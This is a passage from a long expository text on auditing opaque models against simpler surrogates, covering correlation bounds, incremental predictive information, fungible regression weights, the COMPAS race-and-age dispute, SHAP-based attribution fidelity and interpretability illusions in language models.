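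The county then has to consider how serious each change is. A borrower moved up one price band has to pay more, while one who is refused the loan may lose the house. For the county, detaining someone unnecessarily and releasing someone who goes on to commit a violent crime are different kinds of mistake, but each counts as one change. The count also doesn't show which model was right about the 44 people. To find that out, the county would need records of what they later did.

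It also helps to know how often the secret model's decisions change when a different clerk completes the questionnaire. The county could test this by having two clerks complete it separately for the same defendants and scoring both versions. If switching clerks changed 40 decisions in 1,000, the vendor would have little reason to object to a formula that changed 44, unless the formula's changes fell mainly on one group.

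## Does the opaque model carry predictive information that the baseline lacks?

If the secret model was right more often than the formula about the 44 defendants in 1,000 whose decisions would change, the county would lose some accuracy by cancelling the contract. The analyst therefore has to find out whether adding the secret score to the formula's score improves the forecast. Statisticians call this improvement incremental information.

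Any predictive information that the opaque model has and the baseline lacks must be in the residual, the part of the opaque model's score that the baseline doesn't explain. At a correlation of 0.95, the residual is about 10% of the score's variance. It could be noise, or it could include the extra predictive information the county is paying for.

### The limits that the correlation sets

Let f be the secret score, g the formula's score and y the outcome, with all three rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. As before, f is a mixture of g and a rescaled residual e that is uncorrelated with g. The accuracy of the secret score, measured by its correlation with the outcome, therefore has two parts:

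r(f,y) = r(f,g)·r(g,y) + √(1 − r(f,g)²)·r(e,y)

The first part comes from the overlap with the formula and the second from the residual. Because g and e are uncorrelated, the shares of the outcome's variance that they explain add up, and the total cannot exceed 100%. So r(g,y)² + r(e,y)² is at most 1, which limits r(e,y) and gives the lowest and highest possible values of r(f,y):

r(f,y) = r(f,g)·r(g,y) ± √[(1 − r(f,g)²)(1 − r(g,y)²)]

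If the secret score and the formula correlate at 0.95, and the formula correlates with reoffending at 0.50, McCornack's range for the secret score's correlation with reoffending is 0.205 to 0.745. The true value is almost certainly between these extremes, because at either one the two scores together would predict reoffending perfectly.

*Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* (2019) gives a geometric version, in which each correlation is the cosine of an angle. The secret score is about 18 degrees from the formula, and the formula is 60 degrees from the outcome, so the secret score must be between about 42 and 78 degrees from the outcome. Its correlation with the outcome is therefore between 0.205 and 0.745.

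Even a high correlation with the formula may not guarantee that the secret score correlates positively with reoffending. According to R-bloggers' *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least*, two correlations determine the sign of the third only if their squares add up to more than 1. If the two scores correlate at 0.95, the formula's correlation with reoffending would have to be above 0.31. A yes-or-no forecast that is right 65% of the time, about as often as COMPAS, falls just short, with a correlation of 0.30 if it flags half the defendants and half of all defendants reoffend.

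The table shows four possibilities within the range. In every row the scores correlate at 0.95 and the formula alone explains 25% of the variance in reoffending.

| Secret score's correlation with reoffending | Residual's correlation with reoffending | Variance explained by the secret score alone | Variance explained by both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −0.24 | 16% | 31% |
| 0.475 | 0 | 23% | 25% |
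| 0.50 | 0.08 | 25% | 26% |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 36% | 41% |

If the secret score's correlation with reoffending is 0.475, which is 0.95 × 0.50, the score predicts reoffending only through its overlap with the formula. The residual, the part of the score that the formula doesn't account for, is then noise, and the county gains nothing by paying for the score. If the correlation is 0.60, the residual correlates with reoffending at 0.40 and explains a further 16% of the variance in reoffending, although it makes up only a tenth of the score's variance. Both cases are compatible with the analyst's correlation of 0.95 between the score and the formula.

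In the first row, the secret score is less accurate than the formula, yet adding it raises the explained variance from 25% to 31%. This happens if, among defendants with the same formula score, those with higher secret scores reoffend less often. A forecaster who knew this could improve the formula's predictions by lowering them when the secret score is higher than expected and raising them when it is lower. The analyst therefore cannot dismiss the secret score just because the formula is more accurate.

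Someone who knew only the two correlations might reasonably guess that the third is their product, 0.475, which would mean that the secret score adds nothing. A LessWrong discussion, *when is correlation transitive*, includes the objection that people usually know more than that. If the vendor fitted its model to reoffending records and used inputs that the formula lacks, the third correlation is more likely to be above 0.475 than below it.

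### Testing the residual

To test this, the analyst needs defendants for whom the county has both scores and a record of the outcome. Neither the vendor nor the analyst should have used these defendants' records to build a model. Otherwise, a model that had fitted the noise in those records would seem more accurate than it is.

One test compares two forecasts of reoffending, one using the formula's score alone and the other using both scores. The analyst fits both on half the defendants and compares their accuracy on the other half, because adding even a random score never lowers R² on the half used for fitting. In the other test, the analyst fits a line that predicts f from g, then correlates the residuals with reoffending among people not used for fitting. For straight-line models the tests agree, because the gain in R² is the square of the residuals' correlation with reoffending.

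With a small sample, an analyst can miss a residual that helps predict reoffending. With 400 defendants, a residual unrelated to reoffending would show a correlation with it between about −0.10 and 0.10 in 95% of samples, so the analyst could easily miss a true correlation of 0.08. With 10,000 defendants, the range shrinks to ±0.02. An analyst who finds "no significant improvement" should therefore report how large an improvement the test could have missed.

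The secret score can also seem to add information when it only corrects the shape of the formula. Suppose reoffending rises steeply at high values of g, and f follows the same curve. Adding f will improve a straight-line forecast from g, but replacing the line with a curve in g would improve it just as much, so the analyst should try the curve first.

The records may be misleading. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, point out that courts can observe new arrests only among the people they release, who may differ from those they detain in ways the data do not show. Arrests also depend on the police, so a residual that predicts them might reflect where officers patrol. It would then improve the forecast of arrests but not of crime.

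### The noise ceiling

Inconsistency in an opaque model's scores can limit how closely a baseline matches it. Training a neural network usually starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data give somewhat different scores. If two runs correlate at only 0.95, a baseline that correlates at 0.95 with each of them matches them as closely as they match each other. Researchers call this limit a noise ceiling.

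Even so, the baseline may have missed useful information. If the runs differ only by independent noise, that noise is 5% of each run's variance and the other 95% is stable. The baseline leaves nearly 10% of the variance unexplained, so about half of that residual is stable and could help to predict the outcome. A baseline that captured the stable part perfectly would correlate with a single run at √0.95, or about 0.975, which is the actual upper limit. Hoffman's correction for inconsistent judges uses the same square root.

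A developer can separate the two halves by training the model many times and averaging the scores, which removes most of the noise. The county cannot do this because only the vendor could retrain the secret program. The program always gives the same score for the same answers, so any accidents of training stay in its scores. The county can still test the scores against real outcomes, because random variation between training runs does not predict who reoffends.

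### An accurate network and a close surrogate

*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows how much predictive information a small residual can hold. For each task, Eshbaugh trained a neural network and an ordinary linear model on the real outcomes, then fitted a second linear model, the surrogate, to the network's predictions. He measured the surrogate's fidelity by its R² with those predictions, which he called the linearity score.

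He first checked the score on invented data in which the outcome was x·sin(x) plus a little noise, for x between −4 and 4. The curve is symmetric around zero, so a sloping line fits it no better than a flat one. The network explained 98% of the variance and the two linear models explained none. The linearity score was −0.01, close to the expected zero.

The next task was to predict people's medical insurance costs. The surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.96. The models did much less similarly on the actual costs:

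| Model | Fitted to | Variance in actual costs explained |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Actual costs | 87% |
| Ordinary linear model | Actual costs | 78% |
| Linear surrogate | The network's predictions | 67% |

Replacing the network with the surrogate because the two matched so closely would have lowered explained variance by 20 percentage points. Using an ordinary regression instead of the surrogate would have cut that loss by more than half.

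The network's 9-point lead over the ordinary linear model suggests that most of the residual was signal. The surrogate missed 8% of the variance in the network's predictions. If those predictions varied a little less than the costs, as good predictions do, the missing part equaled about 7% of the variance in costs, which is close to the network's lead.

The surrogate's 11-point deficit against the ordinary linear model is harder to explain. In a regression, the best linear formula for the costs is the sum of the best linear formulas for the network's predictions and for its errors. With large samples from the same population, the deficit should therefore equal the part of the network's errors that a linear formula could predict. Those errors were only 13% of the variance in costs. If this accounted for the whole deficit, a linear correction would have removed 11 of those 13 points and the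 network would have explained 98% of the variance, which is hardly believable for medical bills. Details of the fitting or an unrepresentative test sample probably caused much of the deficit, so surrogates may not usually do so much worse than ordinary regressions.

In his last task, Eshbaugh predicted California house prices under distribution shift. Distribution shift means that the cases on which people later use models differ from the cases used to build or compare them. He trained the models on homes in the middle 80% of the income range and tested them both in that range and in the two tails. Errors are in the dataset's own units.

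| Homes tested | Surrogate's R² with the network | Network's typical error | Surrogate's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% of incomes | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The surrogate had the same R² with the network at middle and high incomes, but it was much less accurate than the network at middle incomes and more accurate at high ones. The residual therefore improved predictions for the middle-income group and worsened them for the high-income group, which an auditor could not have learned from R² alone.

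This study is small, with two real datasets and one type of surrogate. That surrogate, a straight-line formula, is also the type least able to approximate a neural network, and curves like those of Tan and colleagues might have kept more of the network's accuracy. The insurance example shows that a surrogate with an R² of 0.92 can lose most of a network's advantage, but not how often that happens.

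### What a network found in mugshots

Ludwig and Mullainathan tested a residual on thousands of real decisions. They trained a neural network to predict from a mugshot alone whether a judge in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, would jail the defendant before trial, not whether the defendant would reoffend. Judges jailed 23% of defendants in the sample, and the rate was 20 percentage points higher in the top quarter of the network's predictions than in the bottom quarter.

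The network's predictions might only have reflected what psychologists already knew about faces. To check, Ludwig and Mullainathan collected each defendant's age, sex and race, and paid people to rate the photographs for skin tone, attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. Other participants looked at pairs of photographs and guessed which person the judge had jailed. Together, these measures explained only 22% of the variance in the network's predictions. They noted that the other 78% could be prediction error, so they turned to the judges' actual decisions in 9,604 cases that had not been used to train the network.

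| Predictors | Variance in judges' decisions explained |
|---|---|
| Known features | 1.62% |
| Network | 3.31% |
| Known features and network | 3.70% |
| Known features, network and people's guesses | 3.80% |

Adding the network to the known features more than doubled the explained variance, raising it by 2.08 percentage points. This gain means that the network's residual correlated with the decisions at about 0.14. Chance would rarely produce a correlation above 0.02 in a sample this large, so the residual contained real signal. The researchers kept another 19,009 cases untouched until the journal had accepted the article, and their main findings held in those cases too.

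They then compared the network with 15 staff from a public defender's office and a legal aid society. In 360 forecasts, the staff's guesses explained 1.65% of the variance in judges' decisions and the network's predictions explained 1.66%. Together they explained 3.38%, whereas combining them would have added nothing if they had relied on the same information. The combined figure is slightly more than the sum of the separate ones, which implies that the guesses and predictions were almost uncorrelated. The sample is small and the exact figures are uncertain, but the result is a clear reason not to treat equally accurate forecasts as interchangeable.

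Finding signal in a residual is easier than saying what it consists of. Ludwig and Mullainathan used a second network to generate pairs of artificial faces that differed in their predicted chance of detention, and asked people to describe the difference. Many said one face looked better groomed. In a second round, with grooming held roughly constant, many said one face was heavier. Judges released well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants more often. But together with everything else the researchers had measured, these two features explained only 2.18% of the variance in judges' decisions. Adding the network's prediction raised this to 3.87%, so most of what the network had found was still unnamed.

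A residual can be informative about one outcome but nearly useless for another. A county that wanted to forecast reoffending might have no use for the network's signal. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that the judges' reliance on faces reflects mistakes, because the network's predictions were too weakly related to new arrests to justify it.

### Language models and brain activity

Neuroscientists have used the same kind of test to ask what language models add to much simpler predictors of brain activity. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues fed 43 models the sentences that people had read or heard while researchers recorded their brain activity. They then fitted weighted sums of each model's internal activity to the recordings. The best model, GPT2-XL, accounted for 100% of the explainable variance in one dataset, meaning all the variance that wasn't due to noise in the recordings.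 Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain activity better. They took both results as evidence that the brain, too, works by predicting the next word.

More than one model may be able to reach the noise ceiling. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the recordings and found that the original study had assigned sentences to the fitting and test sets at random, so sentences from one passage often appeared in both. Because brain activity changes slowly, recordings from neighbouring sentences are similar whatever the sentences mean. A model with no information about language, only about which recordings were close together in time, predicted the test recordings better than GPT2-XL did.

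Feghhi and colleagues then held out whole passages and built a simple baseline from three things: the position of each sentence in its passage, its length, and fixed numerical descriptions of its words that ignore context. They measured how much of GPT2-XL's success the baseline accounted for:

share accounted for = 1 − (R² of both − R² of baseline) / R² of GPT2-XL

If GPT2-XL adds nothing to the baseline, the share is 100%. It was 81% and 90% in the main dataset's two experiments. Calculated the same way, the known features in the mugshot study accounted for 37% of what the network explained about judges' decisions. In the county example where the secret score correlates with reoffending at 0.60, the transparent formula would account for a little over half of what the secret score explains, even though the two correlate at 0.95.

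When Feghhi and colleagues used the best combination of predictors for each small region of the brain image, adding GPT2-XL still raised the explained variance from 2.85% to 3.62% in one experiment and from 4.78% to 5.28% in the other. An untrained GPT2-XL, with random weights, explained essentially no variance beyond what sentence length and position explained. The untrained model's surprisingly good predictions had earlier led researchers to speculate that the design of such models is itself brain-like.

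The same group (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to more models and methods in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. They found that simple baselines accounted for over 80% of what GPT2-XL explained in each of the three datasets from the 2021 study. Adding GPT2-XL to the baseline significantly improved predictions in about 3.4% of the small brain regions in the main dataset. That figure probably understates what the model adds, since a modest improvement in a noisy recording can easily fail to reach significance. The group limits its conclusions to these three datasets, and its earlier paper notes that the gap between simple and complex predictors may be much larger with longer recordings of each person.

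Results from other recordings are mixed. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, compared language models with simple baselines and with meaningless controls, such as random numbers or the model's own activity shifted in time. The models beat the baseline in 196 of 414 comparisons but never beat both the baseline and the best control. However, their predictions correlated positively with the recordings in only 35 of the 414, so we can learn little from this result about models that predict well. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports significant predictions across much of the brain in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English or French. Its authors suggest that the match may come mainly from the meanings of words.

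Even a baseline that accounts for nearly all of the opaque model's predictive power may not show what information the model uses. In one of the three datasets, brain activity rises from word to word as the reader builds up the meaning of the sentence. A word's position in the sentence therefore predicts the activity well, but GPT2-XL might predict it by tracking the meaning. The test measures how much GPT2-XL improves on predictions from position alone. It cannot determine how much of the predictive power they share is due to position and how much to meaning.

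## Do models that agree rely on the same inputs?

Two models can have highly correlated outputs without sharing any inputs. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, perhaps age and years since leaving school, correlate at 0.95 among the county's defendants. If one model outputs x₁ and the other outputs x₂, their outputs also correlate at 0.95.

An auditor can show this by removing the correlation between the inputs. If the auditor replaces each defendant's x₁ with one drawn at random from the other defendants and leaves x₂ alone, the correlation between the outputs falls to about zero. Neither model has changed, so the 0.95 correlation came from the defendants, most of whom left school at about the same age. Even without this change to the data, the models would disagree about a forty-year-old who finished college last year, but the county has too few such defendants to lower the correlation much.

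The same reasoning covers any two weighted sums. If one gives the rescaled inputs the weights a₁, a₂, … and the other b₁, b₂, …, and the inputs vary independently, the correlation between the sums is

r = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / √[(a₁² + a₂² + …)(b₁² + b₂² + …)]

This depends only on the weights. It is 0 for the models above, whose weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0.80 for Dawes's pair, X + 2Y and 2X + Y. In real data the inputs rise and fall together, so r also depends on how strongly the inputs are correlated. Attribution fidelity is how closely two models agree on which inputs change their outputs, and by how much, so it depends only on the models.

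### Fungible weights

Models can also use all the same inputs but rely on them very differently. Waller (2008) explains in *Fungible weights in multiple regression* that a regression with three or more inputs has infinitely many sets of weights that all fit equally well, and only slightly worse than the best set. Waller calls these weights fungible, meaning interchangeable.

Suppose that a regression predicts reoffending from three inputs, each pair of which correlates at 0.5, and that the best weights are 0.20 for every input. Here are the best weights and four of the alternatives:

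| Weights on the three inputs | Correlation with the best predictions | Variance in reoffending explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 1 | 24.0% |
| 0.12, 0.24, 0.24 | 0.99 | 23.5% |
| 0.28, 0.16, 0.16 | 0.99 | 23.5% |
| 0.01, 0.26, 0.26 | 0.95 | 21.7% |
| 0.35, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.95 | 21.7% |

If the secret model gave three inputs equal weights and the analyst's formula gave them weights of 0.01, 0.26 and 0.26, the scores would correlate at 0.95, although the formula would almost ignore the first input. Even at a correlation of 0.99, the weight on one input can be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.28.

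Geometry explains why there are infinitely many alternatives. Each set of predictions can be drawn as an arrow, and a correlation of 0.95 between two sets means their arrows are about 18 degrees apart. With two inputs, all the arrows lie in a plane, and only two directions make that angle with the arrow for the best predictions, one on each side. With three inputs, the arrows fill a three-dimensional space, and infinitely many directions make that angle, forming a cone.

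Collecting more data does not shrink the cone, because the number of defendants is not part of the calculation. A larger sample only makes the estimate of the best weights more precise. Waller and Jones (2009), in *Locating the Extrema of Fungible Regression Weights*, give methods for finding the alternative weights that least resemble the best ones. They use a regression of executives' pay to show how a researcher can check whether a model's weights can be trusted.

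Wainer and Dawes found it reassuring that quite different weights give similar predictions, but this also makes it hard to infer the weights from the predictions. The problem did not affect Tan and colleagues' New York mimic, which matched the scores exactly, but few surrogates fit that well.

Machine-learning researchers call a more general version of this problem the Rashomon effect: many models, not only weighted sums, can be equally accurate while using different features. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025), which deals with surrogates, simple models that stand in for complex computer simulations, argues that accuracy therefore cannot guarantee that a surrogate's explanation reflects the simulator rather than quirks of the surrogate's own method. Its proposed workflow adds a second check that ranks the inputs by influence in each of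 two models and scores how well the rankings match. Two surrogates could pass that check and still share a mistake, so the best comparison would be with the simulator itself.

### COMPAS, race and age

The dispute over COMPAS was about this ambiguity. In 2016 ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants in Broward County, based partly on a regression. The regression predicted whether COMPAS had rated a defendant as medium or high risk, rather than low, from race, sex, age, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person later reoffended. The weight for Black defendants was 0.477 on the log-odds scale, which means their odds of a medium or high rating were 1.6 times those of white defendants who matched them on the other variables. ProPublica concluded that being Black led to a higher score.

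Rudin and colleagues reject that conclusion because age and race are related in the data. The median Black defendant was 27 and the median white defendant 33, and COMPAS gives younger people higher scores. If a regression misdescribes the effect of age, part of that effect can show up as an effect of race, even if COMPAS uses nothing related to race.

The reprinted coefficients show that ProPublica's regression sorted people into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), although Rudin and colleagues say it assumed a straight-line relation between age and the score. Bands have a similar weakness, because the regression treats a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age. By Rudin and colleagues' own estimate, age alone makes the 26-year-old's raw score for general reoffending 0.74 points higher. That difference is larger than the typical error of their models for the same score,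 which was about half a point. If the Black defendants in the middle band are younger than the white ones, which the medians suggest but do not prove, the regression will attribute some of the effect of age to race.

To estimate the age effect, Rudin and colleagues had to work around the inputs missing from the public data, which they thought had undermined earlier reconstructions, including Tan and colleagues'. According to the company's documentation, the raw score is a sum:

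raw score = age term + age-at-first-arrest term + subscales

The subscales cover topics such as criminal history, drug use, and work and education. If none of them can lower the score, the lowest score at each age belongs to people who have zero on every subscale and whose current arrest is their first. These people's scores differ only in the age terms. So Rudin and colleagues plotted every defendant's raw score against age and traced the lower edge of the points.

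The edge falls by 0.056 points per year of age up to 33, by 0.032 from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 after that, whereas the printed formula implies a straight line. The edge for the violence score bends more sharply, falling by 0.205 per year before about 22 and by only 0.025 after 48.

This method assumes that the terms add up, that the subscales never lower a score, and that nearly every age includes at least one person with zero on all the subscales. Rudin and colleagues could check the last assumption fully for one subscale and partly for two others, but they had none of the 12 answers on work and education or the 10 on drugs. Their indirect evidence is that the edge is smooth, and that at many ages several people share exactly the same lowest score, as they would if all their subscales were zero. The bend also remained when they used at most 150 people of each age, so it is not just a result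 of having more young defendants and therefore more extreme scores.

The evidence is weakest for the youngest defendants. The work and education subscale covers whether a person has finished high school and has a trade. If hardly any 18-year-old scores zero on it, the lower edge at that age includes some points for job prospects as well as for age. The edge could still be smooth, with several people sharing the lowest score. Those points might explain part of the steep fall before 22, but not the flattening in middle age. Only the company can check this by comparing the reconstruction with the real formula.

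Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their age term from each score and tried to predict the remainder using criminal history and age, once with race and once without. The table gives the typical error in raw-score points.

| Method | General score, without race | General score, with race | Violence score, without race | Violence score, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.572 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.463 |
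| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosted trees | 0.520 | 0.506 | 0.450 | 0.439 |
| Support vector machine | 0.522 | 0.514 | 0.461 | 0.447 |

Adding race reduced the error by 3% at most. Each model that used race had a counterpart without it that was almost as accurate, so ProPublica's regression cannot prove that COMPAS depends on race or on close substitutes for it. The researchers conclude that any such dependence is weak once age and criminal history are known. This is plausible, but their models have the same ambiguity, and race did reduce the error in all eight comparisons. They also cite Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, who searched all the models that approximate COMPAS well for those that depend most and least on race.

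Criminal history also predicted surprisingly little of what remained of the general score. Rudin and colleagues say this may mean that COMPAS gives criminal history little weight, but they note other possible explanations, including flaws in their data and the influence of answers they didn't have.

### Unequal error rates

None of this affects ProPublica's other main claim, that COMPAS made different mistakes about Black and white defendants. Among people with no later arrest, it had labelled a larger share of Black defendants than of white ones as likely to reoffend. Among people with a later arrest, it had labelled a larger share of white defendants as low risk. Anyone can calculate these rates from the scores and the arrest records without knowing which inputs COMPAS uses, so they would be the same even if Rudin and colleagues' reconstruction were exactly right.

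Rudin and colleagues dispute what the rates mean. They applied a rule that predicts an arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and no one else. The rule wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones, by about 10 percentage points, and wrongly cleared white defendants more often by a similar margin. So a rule that uses only age can produce unequal error rates. The gap for COMPAS was larger, and they suggest that other differences between the groups, such as criminal history, may account for the rest.

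They also argue that ProPublica was inconsistent because it adjusted for age and criminal history in its regression but not in its error rates. A defender of ProPublica could answer that a person wrongly detained suffers the same harm whether the cause was race or age. Knowing the program's inputs would not resolve this disagreement, which is about fairness.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

Researchers who cannot see inside a commercial language model often study an open one, whose internals anyone can download, and hope that the findings carry over. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues partly tested whether they do, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Unlike most stand-ins in such tests, the open models are neither simple nor trained to copy their targets.

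Each model answered 3,270 questions from BoolQ, a benchmark that pairs a short passage with a true-or-false question. For each answer the researchers recorded the log-odds:

ℓ = log P("true") − log P("false")

They then deleted one sentence of the text, ran the model again, and recorded the size and direction of the change in ℓ as that sentence's attribution. They repeated this for every sentence, including the instructions and the question.

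Across the 55 pairs of models, the median r² was 0.718 for the log-odds and 0.451 for the attributions, and the attributions agreed less than the log-odds in every pair. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, the median r² for the attributions fell to 0.168. Random variation between runs does not explain the lower agreement, since repeated runs of the same models showed that this variation would still allow an r² of at least 0.91 for any pair.

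The models' predictions correlate more strongly than their attributions, but much of that gap comes from pooling questions whose right answer is "true" with questions whose right answer is "false". For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, the r² between predictions is 0.66 over all questions, but only 0.42 and 0.35 within the two groups. Both models usually give high log-odds when the answer is "true" and low ones when it is "false", so their outputs form two clusters. A line through two clusters fits well even if the models disagree within each one, much as journal size raised Davis's correlation. This effect largely cancels out in attributions, because each attribution compares a model with itself on the same question.

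These are the medians over all the pairs:

| Questions | r² of predictions | r² of attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Answer is "true" and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Answer is "false" and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

When both models answer correctly, they agree more on which sentences matter than on confidence. The last two rows exaggerate this reversal, because selecting only correct answers narrows the range of log-odds, which lowers the correlation. Even so, the 0.718 mostly reflects that both models tend to answer correctly. The finding of moderate attribution fidelity holds despite the exaggeration. On average, less than half of the variance in one model's responses to deletions matches the other's.

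The pairs of models that agreed most in their predictions also agreed most in their attributions, with a rank correlation of 0.94. A researcher could therefore still choose a stand-in by finding the open model whose predictions best match the commercial one's, then measure separately how far to trust the stand-in's explanations.

How far one model can be trusted to show what another relies on can vary from question to question. Chlenski and colleagues used the open model Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage GPT-4o's answer depended on most. In the third of questions where Qwen's own answer depended most heavily on one sentence, it named the right sentence 82% of the time. In the other two-thirds, it was right 47% of the time. In the top third, chance would give 29%, and picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question would give 63%. Qwen's confidence in its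 answer did not predict whether it would name the right sentence.

The guesses were worst when a commercial model gave a wrong answer and Qwen gave the right one, which is when an auditor might need them most. Even in that favourable third, the two shared a top sentence in only 40–49% of these cases, depending on the commercial model, compared with 66–80% when they made the same mistake. Like Craven and Shavlik's trees, a stand-in helps to explain a model's errors only if it makes the same errors.

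### ShapGAP

Mariotti, Sivaprasad and Alonso Moral (2023) introduced ShapGAP, a measure of attribution fidelity for readable surrogates, in *Beyond Prediction Similarity*. Like Rudin, they worried about surrogates that match a model's predictions for different reasons. ShapGAP relies on SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs. SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each input with the average change in the output when it is added.

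ShapGAP lists the SHAP values that each model gives for a case, measures the distance between the two lists, and averages over n cases:

ShapGAP = (1/n) × Σ distance(SHAP values of f, SHAP values of g)

The distance between the two lists can be Euclidean, which grows with the size of the differences, or cosine, which compares only the lists' directions. Cosine distance ranges from 0 to 2, as *Differential Privacy for Anomaly Detection* (2024) explains. That paper uses the measure for a different purpose, to see how adding noise for privacy changes a model's explanations.

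For a defendant with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, the two models from the start of this section both output 1. The model that reads only x₁ has SHAP values (1, 0), and the one that reads only x₂ has (0, 1). The Euclidean distance between these lists is 1.41 and the cosine distance is 1, so ShapGAP detects a difference between the models even though their outputs are the same.

But this result depends on how SHAP fills in the inputs it has not yet revealed to the model. The figures above assume that SHAP takes those values from randomly chosen defendants. Another version uses values typical of defendants who share the inputs already revealed. Once x₂ = 1 is known, x₁ is probably about 0.95, so SHAP gives x₂ credit even in the model that never uses it. The SHAP values become (0.525, 0.475) for one model and (0.475, 0.525) for the other, and the Euclidean distance between them shrinks to 0.07. A report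 of a small ShapGAP means little unless it specifies the version of SHAP.

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) describes cases in which SHAP assigns a higher value to an input with no influence on a prediction than to the most influential input. The error comes from how SHAP defines the values, so better software would not fix it. Two models could therefore have similar SHAP values without relying on the same inputs.

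Auditors can also use simpler methods from DFKI's catalogue. They can count how many inputs rank among the most important for both models, or compare counterfactuals, which are changes to a case that would reverse each model's decision. Comparing counterfactuals would be useful to the defence lawyer. If the secret model would release the client with one fewer prior conviction, but the surrogate would do so only if the client were five years older, the surrogate is a poor guide to the client's score.

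### Changing one input at a time

The county's analyst can test the formula directly if allowed to run the secret model. For each of several hundred real defendants, the analyst changes one input by a realistic amount, such as adding two prior convictions, and records how much each model's score changes. The analyst then restores that input and changes the next one. With 500 defendants and 26 inputs, this takes 13,000 extra runs of each model, which a computer can do quickly.

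The results should give the average movement in each model's output and the correlation between those movements separately for each input, because an overall figure could hide a large disagreement about one input. If both models are weighted sums, the test recovers their weights exactly, so it would distinguish a model with weights of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20 from one with weights of 0.01, 0.26 and 0.26.

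Some changes to the inputs produce impossible cases, such as a 19-year-old defendant who left school 20 years ago. A model's response to such a case may be weak evidence of how it treats real ones. The analyst should exclude these cases, but if the inputs are strongly correlated, few changes will be left to test. Similarly, deleting a sentence can leave a passage unlike the text the language model normally processes.

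Changing one input at a time also misses inputs that can replace each other. Suppose a model flags anyone with either a violent conviction or a weapons conviction. For a defendant with both, removing either one changes nothing, so both seem irrelevant. The analyst has to remove them together to see their effect. In BoolQ, the answer "false" often depends on something the passage leaves out, and deleting sentences can't trace the answer to any of them.

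Outsiders cannot run COMPAS, so Rudin and colleagues' lower edge serves as a substitute for the test. It compares people of different ages who, if the assumptions hold, differ in nothing else that affects the score.

Glenn Rodríguez needed the test only for his own case. He was refused parole after somebody made a mistake on his COMPAS form, and he could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the mistake had affected his score. He knew his answers, but he also needed to see the score with the wrong one corrected. A surrogate that correlated with COMPAS at 0.95 could have given him the wrong result if it had shifted that answer's weight to another input.

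## Does the agreement hold for cases outside the test?

A correlation describes two models on one set of cases, so the analyst's 0.95 may not hold for other defendants.

Suppose the secret score f depends only on x, the number of prior convictions, and levels off as x grows:

f = 10x − x²/4

The analyst has only defendants with 0 to 4 convictions, with equal numbers at each count. The best straight line through their scores is g = 9x + 0.5.

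| Prior convictions | Secret score | Analyst's line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 19 | 18.5 |
| 4 | 36 | 36.5 |
| 12 | 84 | 108.5 |
| 20 | 100 | 180.5 |

Within the tested range, r is 0.9995 and the line is never off by more than half a point, but at 20 convictions it is off by 80 points. Recalculating r on a wider group might not reveal the problem. If every number of convictions from 0 to 20 were equally common, r would still be 0.97, because r ignores differences in scale. The analyst should therefore also check the size of the errors.

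The age curve that Rudin and colleagues reconstructed for COMPAS has a similar bend. A straight line would fit it well for people under 33, but extending that line to age 70 would put the score about 1.1 points too low, which is twice the typical error of their models.

A high correlation can also come mostly from differences between groups. Suppose half the defendants are under 25. Both models give this group an average of 70 and older defendants an average of 40, with a standard deviation of 5 within each group. If d is the distance between the averages in standard deviations (here 6) and ρ is the correlation within each group, the overall correlation is

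r = (d²/4 + ρ) / (d²/4 + 1)

Even if the scores are uncorrelated within each group, the overall correlation r is 0.90. If the correlation within each group, ρ, is 0.5, r is 0.95. If a county later used the scores only to choose among under-25s for a youth programme, the correlation would be 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, although neither model had changed. Models that use different but correlated inputs also agree less once those inputs are no longer correlated. Eshbaugh's housing surrogate also matched its network much less closely on low-income homes.

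### Simplified transformers and unfamiliar brackets

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested how far a surrogate's agreement with an opaque model extends when researchers can run both on any input. Their opaque models were small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, trained on 200,000 strings of balanced brackets. The strings used 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To predict the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

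A transformer does this through attention. Each position in the string has a list of numbers called a query, and the positions it can look back to have lists called keys. The better a key matches the query, the more information passes from that position. These models had two layers, and the second used attention to find the matching bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified that step as follows:

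1. They ran a trained model on 1,000 training strings and collected the keys and queries, each 32 numbers long.
2. They found the few directions in which these lists varied most and discarded the rest.
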